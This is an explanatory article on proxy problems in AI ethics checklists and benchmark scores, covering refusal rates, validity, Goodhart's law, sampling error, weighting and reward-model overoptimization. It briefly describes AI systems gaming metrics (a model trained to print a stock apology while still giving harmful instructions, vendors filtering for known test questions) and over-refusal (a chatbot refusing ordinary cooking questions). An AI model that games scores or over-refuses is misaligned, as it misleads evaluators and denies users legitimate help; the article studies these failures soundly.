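# Proxy problems in ethics checklists and numeric scores for AI systems

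## What does it mean for a score to stand in for a value?

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of a value they cannot measure directly. "Value" here means whatever an evaluation is meant to protect or promote, such as fairness, honesty or the avoidance of harm. Companies, regulators and researchers count things like how many items on an ethics form have a satisfactory answer, or how often a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a weapon. They use these counts to decide which AI systems to buy, release or restrict. A proxy problem arises when a system can do well on the count but badly on the value, or the reverse.

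Many of these counts come from checklists and benchmarks. A checklist is a fixed list of questions or requirements that someone answers item by item, with or without points. A benchmark is a dataset paired with a scoring metric (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*), and researchers use it to compare AI models on the same test items. Either can produce a target, which is a proxy that someone is rewarded for improving or has a duty to meet. For example, a refusal rate reported in a research paper is a proxy, and the same rate also becomes a target if a contract makes payment depend on it.

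Hardly anyone wants a proxy for its own sake. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that users and policymakers care about a system's mathematical ability, not really about its score on any particular maths benchmark. Similarly, in ethics, a hospital that buys a chatbot wants its patients not to come to harm, and the chatbot's refusals are useful only if they help prevent that harm.

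### From a principle to a verdict

To judge a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) against a value, evaluators turn a principle into a criterion, the criterion into test questions, the model's replies into recorded answers, the answers into a score, and the score into a decision by applying a threshold. Each step loses part of the original value. Avoiding harm is a good value to trace through these steps because one common measure of it, the share of harmful requests the model refuses, looks so direct.

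The principle is that the system should not cause harm. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) would call harm avoidance a construct, an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. The paper uses "criterion" for something observable, which here is that the model refuses when a user asks for something harmful. Moving from the construct to the criterion already leaves out a great deal. A model can also hurt people who asked for nothing harmful, for instance by giving them bad medical advice, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that. The criterion also misses the harm that over-refusal can do, when a model turns away harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

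Next, someone has to write the requests. People can ask for harmful things in endless ways, and a test holds only a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, used 50 chemistry requests that ask how to alter a compound to make it more toxic, corrosive or otherwise dangerous. These are a reasonable sample of one kind of misuse, but they don't cover others, such as fraud or stalking. The writers must also decide which requests count as harmful. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests on ten sensitive topics into five levels, from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones. The borderline level is the largest, with a third of the requests. Measuring the "share of harmful requests refused" requires a line between harmful and harmless somewhere near that level, and moving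 the line can change the share.

The model then replies in sentences, and a person or a program sorts each reply into a category. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* used four: full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For part of the analysis, the researchers merged these into "refused" and "complied", so a reply that declines but gives away part of the recipe can count the same as a full refusal. Replies can also be misclassified. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reports low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a test of 100 unsafe prompts. Those models had steered the user towards sources of support instead of doing what the prompts asked, but the small language model that coded the replies labelled this "engage" because it was not a clean refusal. Such a reply is arguably better than a refusal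 for a person in distress, but it lowered the models' refusal score.

A refusal rate, the percentage of requests a model refuses, doesn't show which requests the model failed to refuse. A rate of 98% is the same whether the two failures in 100 were crude limericks or routes to a nerve agent. The choice of what to count also makes a large difference. When Lee and colleagues put their chemistry requests to OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna directly, with no trick wording, the model gave a harmful answer 2.7% of the time and explicitly refused only 46.0% of the time. About half the replies were neither. The refusal rate alone makes the model look reckless, even though it rarely gave a harmful answer.

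Lee and colleagues are wary of treating the harmful-answer rate as the better proxy. They grant that a reply can fall short of a refusal without helping anyone do harm, but when only a technical error prevented harm, they doubt that the protection will last as models improve. A low count of harmful answers can reflect incompetence as well as restraint, and only restraint has much to do with the value.

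Someone still has to set a threshold before a percentage can be used to judge a system. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that sets its thresholds openly. The score is the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standards, and it is converted into one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires at most 0.1%, or one violating response in a thousand. The other grades depend on how the system's score compares with that of a reference system. A buyer who reads "Good" therefore learns how the system compares with another, which is useful, but not how often it does harm.

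The last step is the decision to buy, release or regulate a system. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings significantly more obligations. The people who make such decisions may never see the test questions or know where somebody drew the line between borderline and harmful. Each earlier step may have been defensible, but the decision-makers receive a word like "safe" without learning which users and uses it applies to or how safety was scored.

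### Reliable is not the same as valid

Evaluators describe the quality of a test with two terms from psychology, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts that psychologists developed formal checks of construct validity for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next, and validity to systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction every time.

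A score can be perfectly reliable and still rank models in the wrong order on the value it stands in for. Suppose a program counts a reply as a refusal whenever it contains the words "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and two models each receive the same ten harmful requests. Model A uses the phrase every time but still gives the instructions in four cases. Model B never uses it, and instead explains the danger and suggests where to get help. The program gives A ten out of ten and B zero, even though only A gave harmful instructions. Repeating the test later or on another computer would give the same scores, as long as the models behaved the same way.

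Suppose the program were replaced by three human readers who understand the task but disagree about hard cases. They might give model A scores of six, five and seven, when the true score is six. Their scores are less reliable than the program's but far more valid. Averaging over more readers will reduce the error from their disagreement, but running the program again won't correct its error, which is the same each time.

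Salaudeen and colleagues adopt the view that validity belongs to the claim someone makes from a test as much as to the test itself. The program's result fully supports the claim "Model A printed the phrase in ten replies out of ten" but does not support "Model A avoids harm" at all. A poor test of a broad quality may still be a sound test of a narrow one, but the further a claim goes beyond what someone measured, the more evidence it needs.

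### Where Goodhart's law comes from

So far nobody in the story has tried to raise a score. When people use a measure as a target, it tends to lose its link with what it measured. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) tells its history. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Economists have several ways of totalling the money in an economy, and each country tended to pick the total that had until then moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The oil shock and other upheavals would explain some of the breakdown,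 but in most countries it was especially bad for the total that the bank had chosen.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, this was a half-joking aside based on limited observation and no deeper theory. It was also narrower than its reputation, since it described a tendency in statistical relationships between two quantities and did not claim that every target fails or that measurement is futile.

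The American social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, judges that Campbell seems to have had it first. Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator, such as crime rates or school test results, to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. This goes beyond Goodhart's remark because it also predicts damage to the activity itself. One of Campbell's examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some that other people had committed, which improved the department's figures but made justice worse.

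The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, on the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accountability, and *Building less-flawed metrics*, the later published version of Manheim's paper, credits Hoskin with the paraphrase. The sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to", which helps make it memorable but may lead readers who know only this version to expect a certainty that Goodhart never offered.

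### Poor proxies and spoiled proxies

Goodhart's law describes a proxy that was sound until it became a target. People often cite it for any misleading measure, including proxies that were poor from the start.

BBQ, a question-answering benchmark from 2022 designed to detect social bias in language models, is probably a poor proxy. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. The ranking by BBQ's accuracy score was closer to the rankings from tests of reasoning than to those from other tests of bias, so a model may do well on BBQ largely because it is good at working out answers. However, the other bias tests may have faults of their own, and Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often agree only weakly. Developers have a motive to optimize for BBQ, because it is often the only bias benchmark that companies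 report for new commercial models, and doing so could have made it a worse test of bias. But Desai and colleagues note that an analysis from 2023 had already placed BBQ closer to reasoning than to bias, which makes it more likely that the weakness was there early on.

Manheim illustrates how a proxy can be spoiled with an imagined teacher who correctly notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher then announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks, and students fill the class with questions that get in the way of learning. Campbell described a real case in Texarkana, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to particular items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under ordinary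 teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose that value when the scores become the goal.

A poor proxy needs replacing with something closer to the value, whereas a spoiled one may need protection from the people or processes that optimize for it. Researchers can expose a poor proxy before anyone uses it by comparing it with other measures, but no study done in advance can establish that a good proxy will remain good once it becomes a target. For example, validating a benchmark carefully before developers train on it provides little evidence about the models they train afterwards. A poor proxy also leaves people more to exploit, since on Manheim's account they exploit the difference between the reward and the true goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms by which optimizing for a proxy can make it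 fail.

### Who or what pushes on the score

Optimisation pressure is how hard people or algorithms push to improve a proxy. In AI evaluation, it comes mainly from selecting among systems by the proxy, training on it and deliberately gaming it.

The most familiar proxy problem comes from the people who fill in the forms. An employee who completes an ethics checklist for a company's product can usually tell which answers will look good, and changing an answer is easier than changing the product. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a related problem, in which people know that an algorithm will judge them by certain traits and spend effort or money altering those traits to get a better result. On checklists too, false or generous answers are likely to be more common where they are easy to give and nobody checks them.

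Developers also put pressure on a score when they use it to choose among models, even if no one is dishonest. A company trains several versions of a system, runs the same benchmark on each and releases the one with the highest score. If the scores differ partly for reasons unrelated to the value, some of the winner's lead will come from those reasons. The pressure is greater when the company chooses among twenty versions than between two.

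Scores also stand in for values during training. Thomas (2019) observes in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that most current approaches to AI work by optimising metrics. Developers express what they want as a number, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to improve that number. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* compares this to competition among people in institutions, where a number also stands in for an abstract goal. The comparison works up to a point, but an employee completing a form usually knows what it is for and may hesitate to answer against its purpose, whereas a training algorithm receives only the number. If developers trained a model against the phrase-counting program described earlier, it would learn to print the apology, and the score would not penalise it for printing the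 instructions underneath.

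## Why does a number look more certain than it is?

A score can mislead people even when nobody has gamed it and no algorithm has trained on it. Someone who gives a verdict in words can add "probably" or "except on medical questions", but a figure like 90% leaves out such qualifications. It also omits any doubts its makers had about which items to include, which answers were right, whether the items covered the value at all, and how much each part should count.

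### Sampling error

Suppose a model answers 180 of a test's 200 items correctly and scores 90%. Another 200 items from the same pool would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically falls from the score on the whole pool. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. If testers repeated the test many times with new items from the pool, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's score on the whole pool.

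The interval matters most when two scores are close. If a second model gets 87% on 200 other items, the three-point gap has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the second model could well be the better one. Giving both models the same items and comparing them item by item usually narrows the margin. Using more items also helps, but slowly. Cutting the margin around a 90% score from four points to one takes about 3,500 items in total.

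Even this interval is often too narrow, because the formula assumes that every item is an independent random draw. *Dual Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), has 200 "Social" cases built from only 40 templates. If the cases from each template always passed or failed together, the 200 items would give only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval around 90% would stretch from about 81% to 99%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used random sampling for any of their items. A maths benchmark that takes its questions from a no-calculator exam, for instance, will only have numbers that are easy to calculate with, and its error bar doesn't cover the chance that a model fails on harder ones.

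League tables of models hide the same noise. In one public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. *AI Cartography* (2026) re-ranks the models on a leaderboard by an estimate of general ability that allows for noise in the benchmarks. Only one model from the original top 1% stays there, although about 90% of the models in the original top tenth remain in the top tenth. Buyers often want to know which model is strongest, and a leaderboard may be a poor guide to that even if it identifies the strong models fairly well.

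### Wrong labels

An error bar also doesn't account for mistakes in the labels. A label is the verdict attached to a test item, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and the program marks the model against it. Suppose there are only two possible labels and 5% of the items are mislabeled at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will then match the labels only 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), and a flawless model will score 95%. Adding more items with the same rate of mistakes narrows the error bar but doesn't correct the score.

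In ethics it can be hard to tell whether a label is wrong. The safety benchmark developers interviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) described difficulty getting raters to agree. If six out of ten raters call a reply harmful and the dataset records only the majority view, the other four judgments are lost, and a model that agrees with them is marked wrong. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that consistent disagreement between demographic groups about the same scenario is worth keeping because it shows whose values the benchmark reflects.

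Developers increasingly use language models as graders. Yu and colleagues did so in a trial benchmark of chatbots' replies to American teenagers with mental-health problems, then checked 30 of the grades against an expert's. The two agreed on 77%, and mostly disagreed where the expert inferred something that nobody in the conversation had stated outright, which is a worrying weakness in a grader when the subject is suicide. With only 30 items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

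Some uses have no answer key. For these, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes other checks, such as whether the scores separate a safer system from a less safe one of equal ability, and whether they stay stable when testers repeat the test. Passing these checks is a good sign, but the paper leaves it to experts in the relevant field to judge whether the test measures the right thing.

### The choice of what to measure

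People who choose a test often decide which model will rank first without knowing it. Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks that test for both gender bias and racial bias. The gender and race parts of the same benchmark ranked models more similarly than the gender parts of different benchmarks did. If these tests mostly measured the prejudice in their names, different tests of gender bias should rank models alike. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers also found that a shared scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement better than a shared topic did.

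Two tests of bias may disagree even if both are sound, because bias may have many sides and each test may capture a different one. In that case, a developer who reports a single "bias score" has chosen one side, and a reader can't tell from the score how the models would have ranked on another.

Test makers also have to decide whether some failures are worse than others, but most avoid doing so. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for where one degree ends and the next begins. Scores on a finer scale can also mislead. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users seem likely to encounter about half as much harm, but Yu and colleagues point out that usually nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

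### The choice of weights

Many evaluations combine several scores into a composite score, one number made by weighting the parts and adding them up. Take two imaginary systems with scores out of 100:

| System | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency | Equal weights | Fairness counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 72 | 75.7 | 74.3 |

B scores higher overall if the three values count equally, but A does if fairness counts for half and the others for a quarter each. If privacy and transparency share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when fairness has about 40% of the weight. Equal weights count a point of fairness the same as a point of privacy, while the other scheme counts it double. Neither ratio comes from a measurement. If each of the six scores came from its own 200 test items, sampling error alone would give the gap between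 the systems a margin of error of about five points, so neither lead would be secure even if everyone agreed on the weights.

Weighting things equally is still a choice, because there is more than one way to do it. *Dual Exam* normally gives every item the same weight, so areas with more items count for more. When its four areas count equally instead, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth place to second, though GPT-6 Astra stays first.

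Overlapping tests also give hidden extra weight to the ability they share. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Two of the six ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted roughly the same ability twice. Dropping one of the two moved the leading model to fourth place. In 10,000 trials with random weights, the winner changed 38% of the time, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of those weightings were so lopsided that few people would choose them, and when the weights stayed close to equal, the winner changed in only 12% of trials. Still, the overall leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so someone who had picked it for mathematics would be disappointed.

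Rankings from other composites change much less when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests models at running an online shop, has the same top four and the same last place under three weightings. In *DSAEval* (2026), a test of data-science agents, one system comes first under 60 of 66 weightings. A system that matches or beats a rival on every part will score at least as high under any weighting. The weights determine which system ranks higher when each is better on some parts, as with A and B.

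Such cases are more likely when values conflict. Desai and colleagues found that models which are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no composite that gives both a positive weight can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. Among 188 well-known models, two of the six benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit is 0.42. Across all 4,576 models the same two were positively correlated, so the conflict depends on which models are compared. A composite of two strongly opposed scores is a poor guide to at least one of them, which is one reason some researchers want evaluators to report several metrics separately.

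### What 445 benchmarks report

*Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, gives an idea of how often benchmark makers address these doubts. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models cut these to 2,189. A small language model screened out papers clearly off the subject, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. They recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

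Of the papers, 78.2% defined the quality they were testing, though 47.8% of those definitions concerned a quality whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". About half, 53.4%, offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and the rest left readers to guess whether a difference between two models was due to chance.

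These percentages are uncertain too. One reviewer coded most of the papers. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a figure like 47.8% is less exact than its decimal suggests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. But the shortage of statistical tests is probably real, because it is fairly easy to check whether a paper contains one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests.

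Safety researchers are usually aware of the problem. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but the scores mostly come without uncertainty intervals. When someone copies a score onto a slide, the audience doesn't see the disclaimer.

### Why institutions trust numbers

Institutions rely heavily on figures despite this much doubt. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that people in business and government turn to numbers largely because outsiders don't trust their judgement. He says numbers become most important "where elites are weak" and where people suspect private deals. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed cost-benefit analysis for its dams and waterways while rival agencies and companies attacked its decisions. By contrast, Victorian actuaries had more standing,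 and could tell Parliament that valuing an insurance company took a skill that no fixed rule could replace.

In a later article, *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter adds that unwritten expertise works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal reasoning suits a large public. AI evaluation has moved from the first setting to the second. Ten researchers who work together can talk through a model's odd behaviour. A hospital in another country can't join that conversation, but it can read a score. A fixed scoring rule also makes it harder for an official to favour a friend's product.

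Porter's account also suggests why the uncertainty tends to be left out. An official who adopts a score to end an argument is unlikely to want to publish an interval that shows two bidders tied, or a second set of weights that reverses the result, because either would restart the argument. The official need not be dishonest and may well believe the number. A government that scores an ethics questionnaire may also find a percentage easier to defend than a page of reasons.

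### When the metric takes over

A person can use a rough number while remembering that it is rough. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) is about people who forget. In Nguyen's definition, value capture starts when a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning.

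Nguyen describes a couple on a long holiday who turned down the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the step targets on their fitness trackers. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than friendship, but put steps first because steps had a number attached. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a larger case, the effect of the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had often thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and looked for a school with a matching mission. Afterwards, most seemed to take for granted that they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

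Rewards explain part of this, since employers read the rankings too. They explain less about the response to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers called the ranking a gross oversimplification in a long report published with it. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on raising their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward. This suggests that printing a caveat beside a score may not keep people from taking the score too seriously.

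People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone can aim for a daily step count, stop after a few months to ask whether they feel healthier, and give it up if they don't. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which people still name their old value but judge every case by the metric. A safety team could do this if it sincerely said it wanted to prevent harm but settled each disagreement by the refusal rate. Unlike people who game a score, who know that it differs from the value, this team would have lost sight of the difference and would see no reason to look for harms that the rate misses.

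Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. A ready-made value saves effort and can help people do things they already wanted to do, such as exercise. But it fits them less well, because institutions need values they can count the same way everywhere, and people live better with values they have adjusted through experience. The evidence that value capture happens is suggestive. Espeland and Sauder worked partly from applicants' online discussions, which don't clearly show whether applicants wanted a high rank for itself or for the jobs that come with it. Nguyen's cases come from fitness, education and government, so applying the idea to the safety team above is an extrapolation.

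### Do formulas beat judgement?

Defenders of scores can fairly reply that human judgement is uncertain too, and often worse. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of this kind on health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same result for the same case, while a person may not.

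Formulas do not always outperform experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement. The formulas that caught more cases of disease generally also produced more false alarms. The review had few studies to draw on, and its findings do not show that experts can safely ignore formulas.

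Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed in 1979 that a formula can predict well without carefully chosen weights. If experts pick sensible factors and someone puts them on a common scale and adds them up, the total often predicts better than the experts do. The weights decided the result for systems A and B, but they mattered less for Dawes because his factors all helped predict the same outcome, so most sensible weightings put people in much the same order. Fairness and privacy needn't predict any common outcome, and a buyer choosing between A and B cares more about one close comparison than about the general order.

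All of this research depends on an outcome that someone can observe later. Researchers can see whether a prisoner reoffends, then count how often the formula and the expert were right. Without that record, Meehl could not have told which was more accurate. The composite scores of A and B can't be checked this way. No later event will prove that 77.5 was the correct ethics score, so nobody can adjust the weights to fit an outcome or show that the formula beat a committee.

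Parts of an ethics score can be checked against outcomes, or something close to them. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard psychological questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then tested them on realistic tasks. For sexism, they asked for reference letters for men and women and counted stereotyped words. For racism, they checked whether a model steered white users towards better-off neighbourhoods than it did Black users. For morality, they looked at the model's advice on everyday dilemmas.

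The questionnaire scores correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.47). But the scores were only weakly related to behaviour, or related in the wrong direction. Models with low sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire statements may set off safeguards that an ordinary request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each trait, and a word count is itself a proxy for sexism. Even so, reading a few of each model's letters would probably have been a better way to choose a model than relying on its sexism score.

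The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how systems behave in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. A Meehl-style comparison needs records like these, and where they exist, a formula that predicts harm better than experts do should be preferred. But the records can't determine how much weight each kind of harm should get. If complete records showed that A's users suffered less discrimination and B's users had less of their data leaked, someone would still have to decide how much privacy a gain in fairness is worth.

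## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the value?

Once a buyer has agreed on the weights, corrected the labels and allowed for sampling error, the score may track the value well across the AI systems on sale today. It can still mislead the buyer about the highest-scoring system, or about next year's systems, whose developers will have worked to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the reasons into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and several can operate at once.

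### Four mechanisms

In the regressional case, selecting for a high score also selects for a large error in the score. In Manheim's basketball example, height and skill are correlated, but the best few players among very tall people are probably not the tallest. A hospital that tests 20 chatbots on harmful requests and buys the top scorer will likewise tend to get a fairly safe chatbot that was also lucky with the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

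Extremal failures happen when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the value no longer holds. Among chatbots that refuse between 50% and 90% of harmful requests, the ones that refuse more may well do less harm. A developer who pushes the refusal rate to 100% may end up with a chatbot that refuses every question about knives, including how to sharpen one for cooking. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than it looked in ordinary cases. At other times the conditions change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

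In the causal mechanism, someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link to the value. For example, companies that care about fairness might tend to publish long fairness reports, which would make length a rough guide to care. If a regulator then makes long reports compulsory, every company will hire someone to write one, and length will no longer separate the careful companies from the careless, even if every report is accurate. This can happen even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has a perfectly good model of wind speeds but makes it inaccurate by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

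Adversarial failures come from other people who have their own goals. A vendor who finds out which questions the hospital asks can add a filter that recognises them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", in which an incentive creates bad behaviour. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if an AI company paid testers for each harmful reply they found, the testers might report the same weakness many times in slightly different words.

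It is hard to tell from a bad result which mechanism caused it. If the winning chatbot does worse on a fresh test, it may have been lucky the first time, or its developer may have seen the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, treats the four categories as candidate explanations. Each one needs its own evidence, such as proof that someone manipulated the test.

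### Picking the best of twenty

A simple calculation illustrates the regressional mechanism. Suppose a proxy and the value are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6, and a company picks the highest-scoring of 20 models. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A model's expected value is its proxy score multiplied by the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations from their means. The winner's expected value is therefore 0.6 × 1.87, or 1.12 standard deviations above the mean.

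Suppose true differences in safety between models have a standard deviation of 6 points, and luck on the test adds independent error with a standard deviation of 8. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(36 + 64) = 10, and their correlation with true safety is 6/10. The winning model scores 18.7 points above average, but only 6.7 of those points reflect safety and the other 12 are luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the real share of the lead is the variance of the value divided by the total variance, which is 36/100 here.

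The table shows how the result changes with the number of candidates and the correlation, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy score | Expected value, correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
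| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the gap between score and value grows from 0.23 with two candidates to 0.75 with 20 and 1.30 with 1,000, but the value rises too. The company gets 60% of what it would gain if it could see the value directly, whereas choosing at random gives an expected value of zero. It would be mistaken, though, to take the winner's score as the winner's value. It would also do better to improve the test than to look at more models. Choosing from 20 candidates with a correlation of 0.9 gives a higher expected value than choosing from 100 with a correlation of 0.6. Extra candidates add less and less. With 20 candidates the winner's expected score is 1.87, and doubling it would take roughly 6,000.

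### When the value starts to fall

The value can also fall as the proxy rises, which this mechanism alone can't explain. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed this in 2022. They studied reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and score new answers. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its choices, then optimised a language model of the GPT-3 generation against each proxy.

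One method they used was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to the same question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the proxy score of the chosen answer kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers fitted the gold score R with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is 0 when n is 1, about 2 when n is 20 and about 10 when n is 60,000. The coefficient α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to n = 60,000.

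Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be very gradual. If α/β were 4, for instance, the gain would peak at about 150 answers and would not disappear until about 24 million. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers, followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), with its own coefficients. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

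Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. If longer answers are usually better in a proxy's training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what judges choose and what is good.

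Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and found that performance grows roughly with the square root of either KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, more optimisation does not improve performance unless the proxy learns from more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum performance by only about 40%.

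### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

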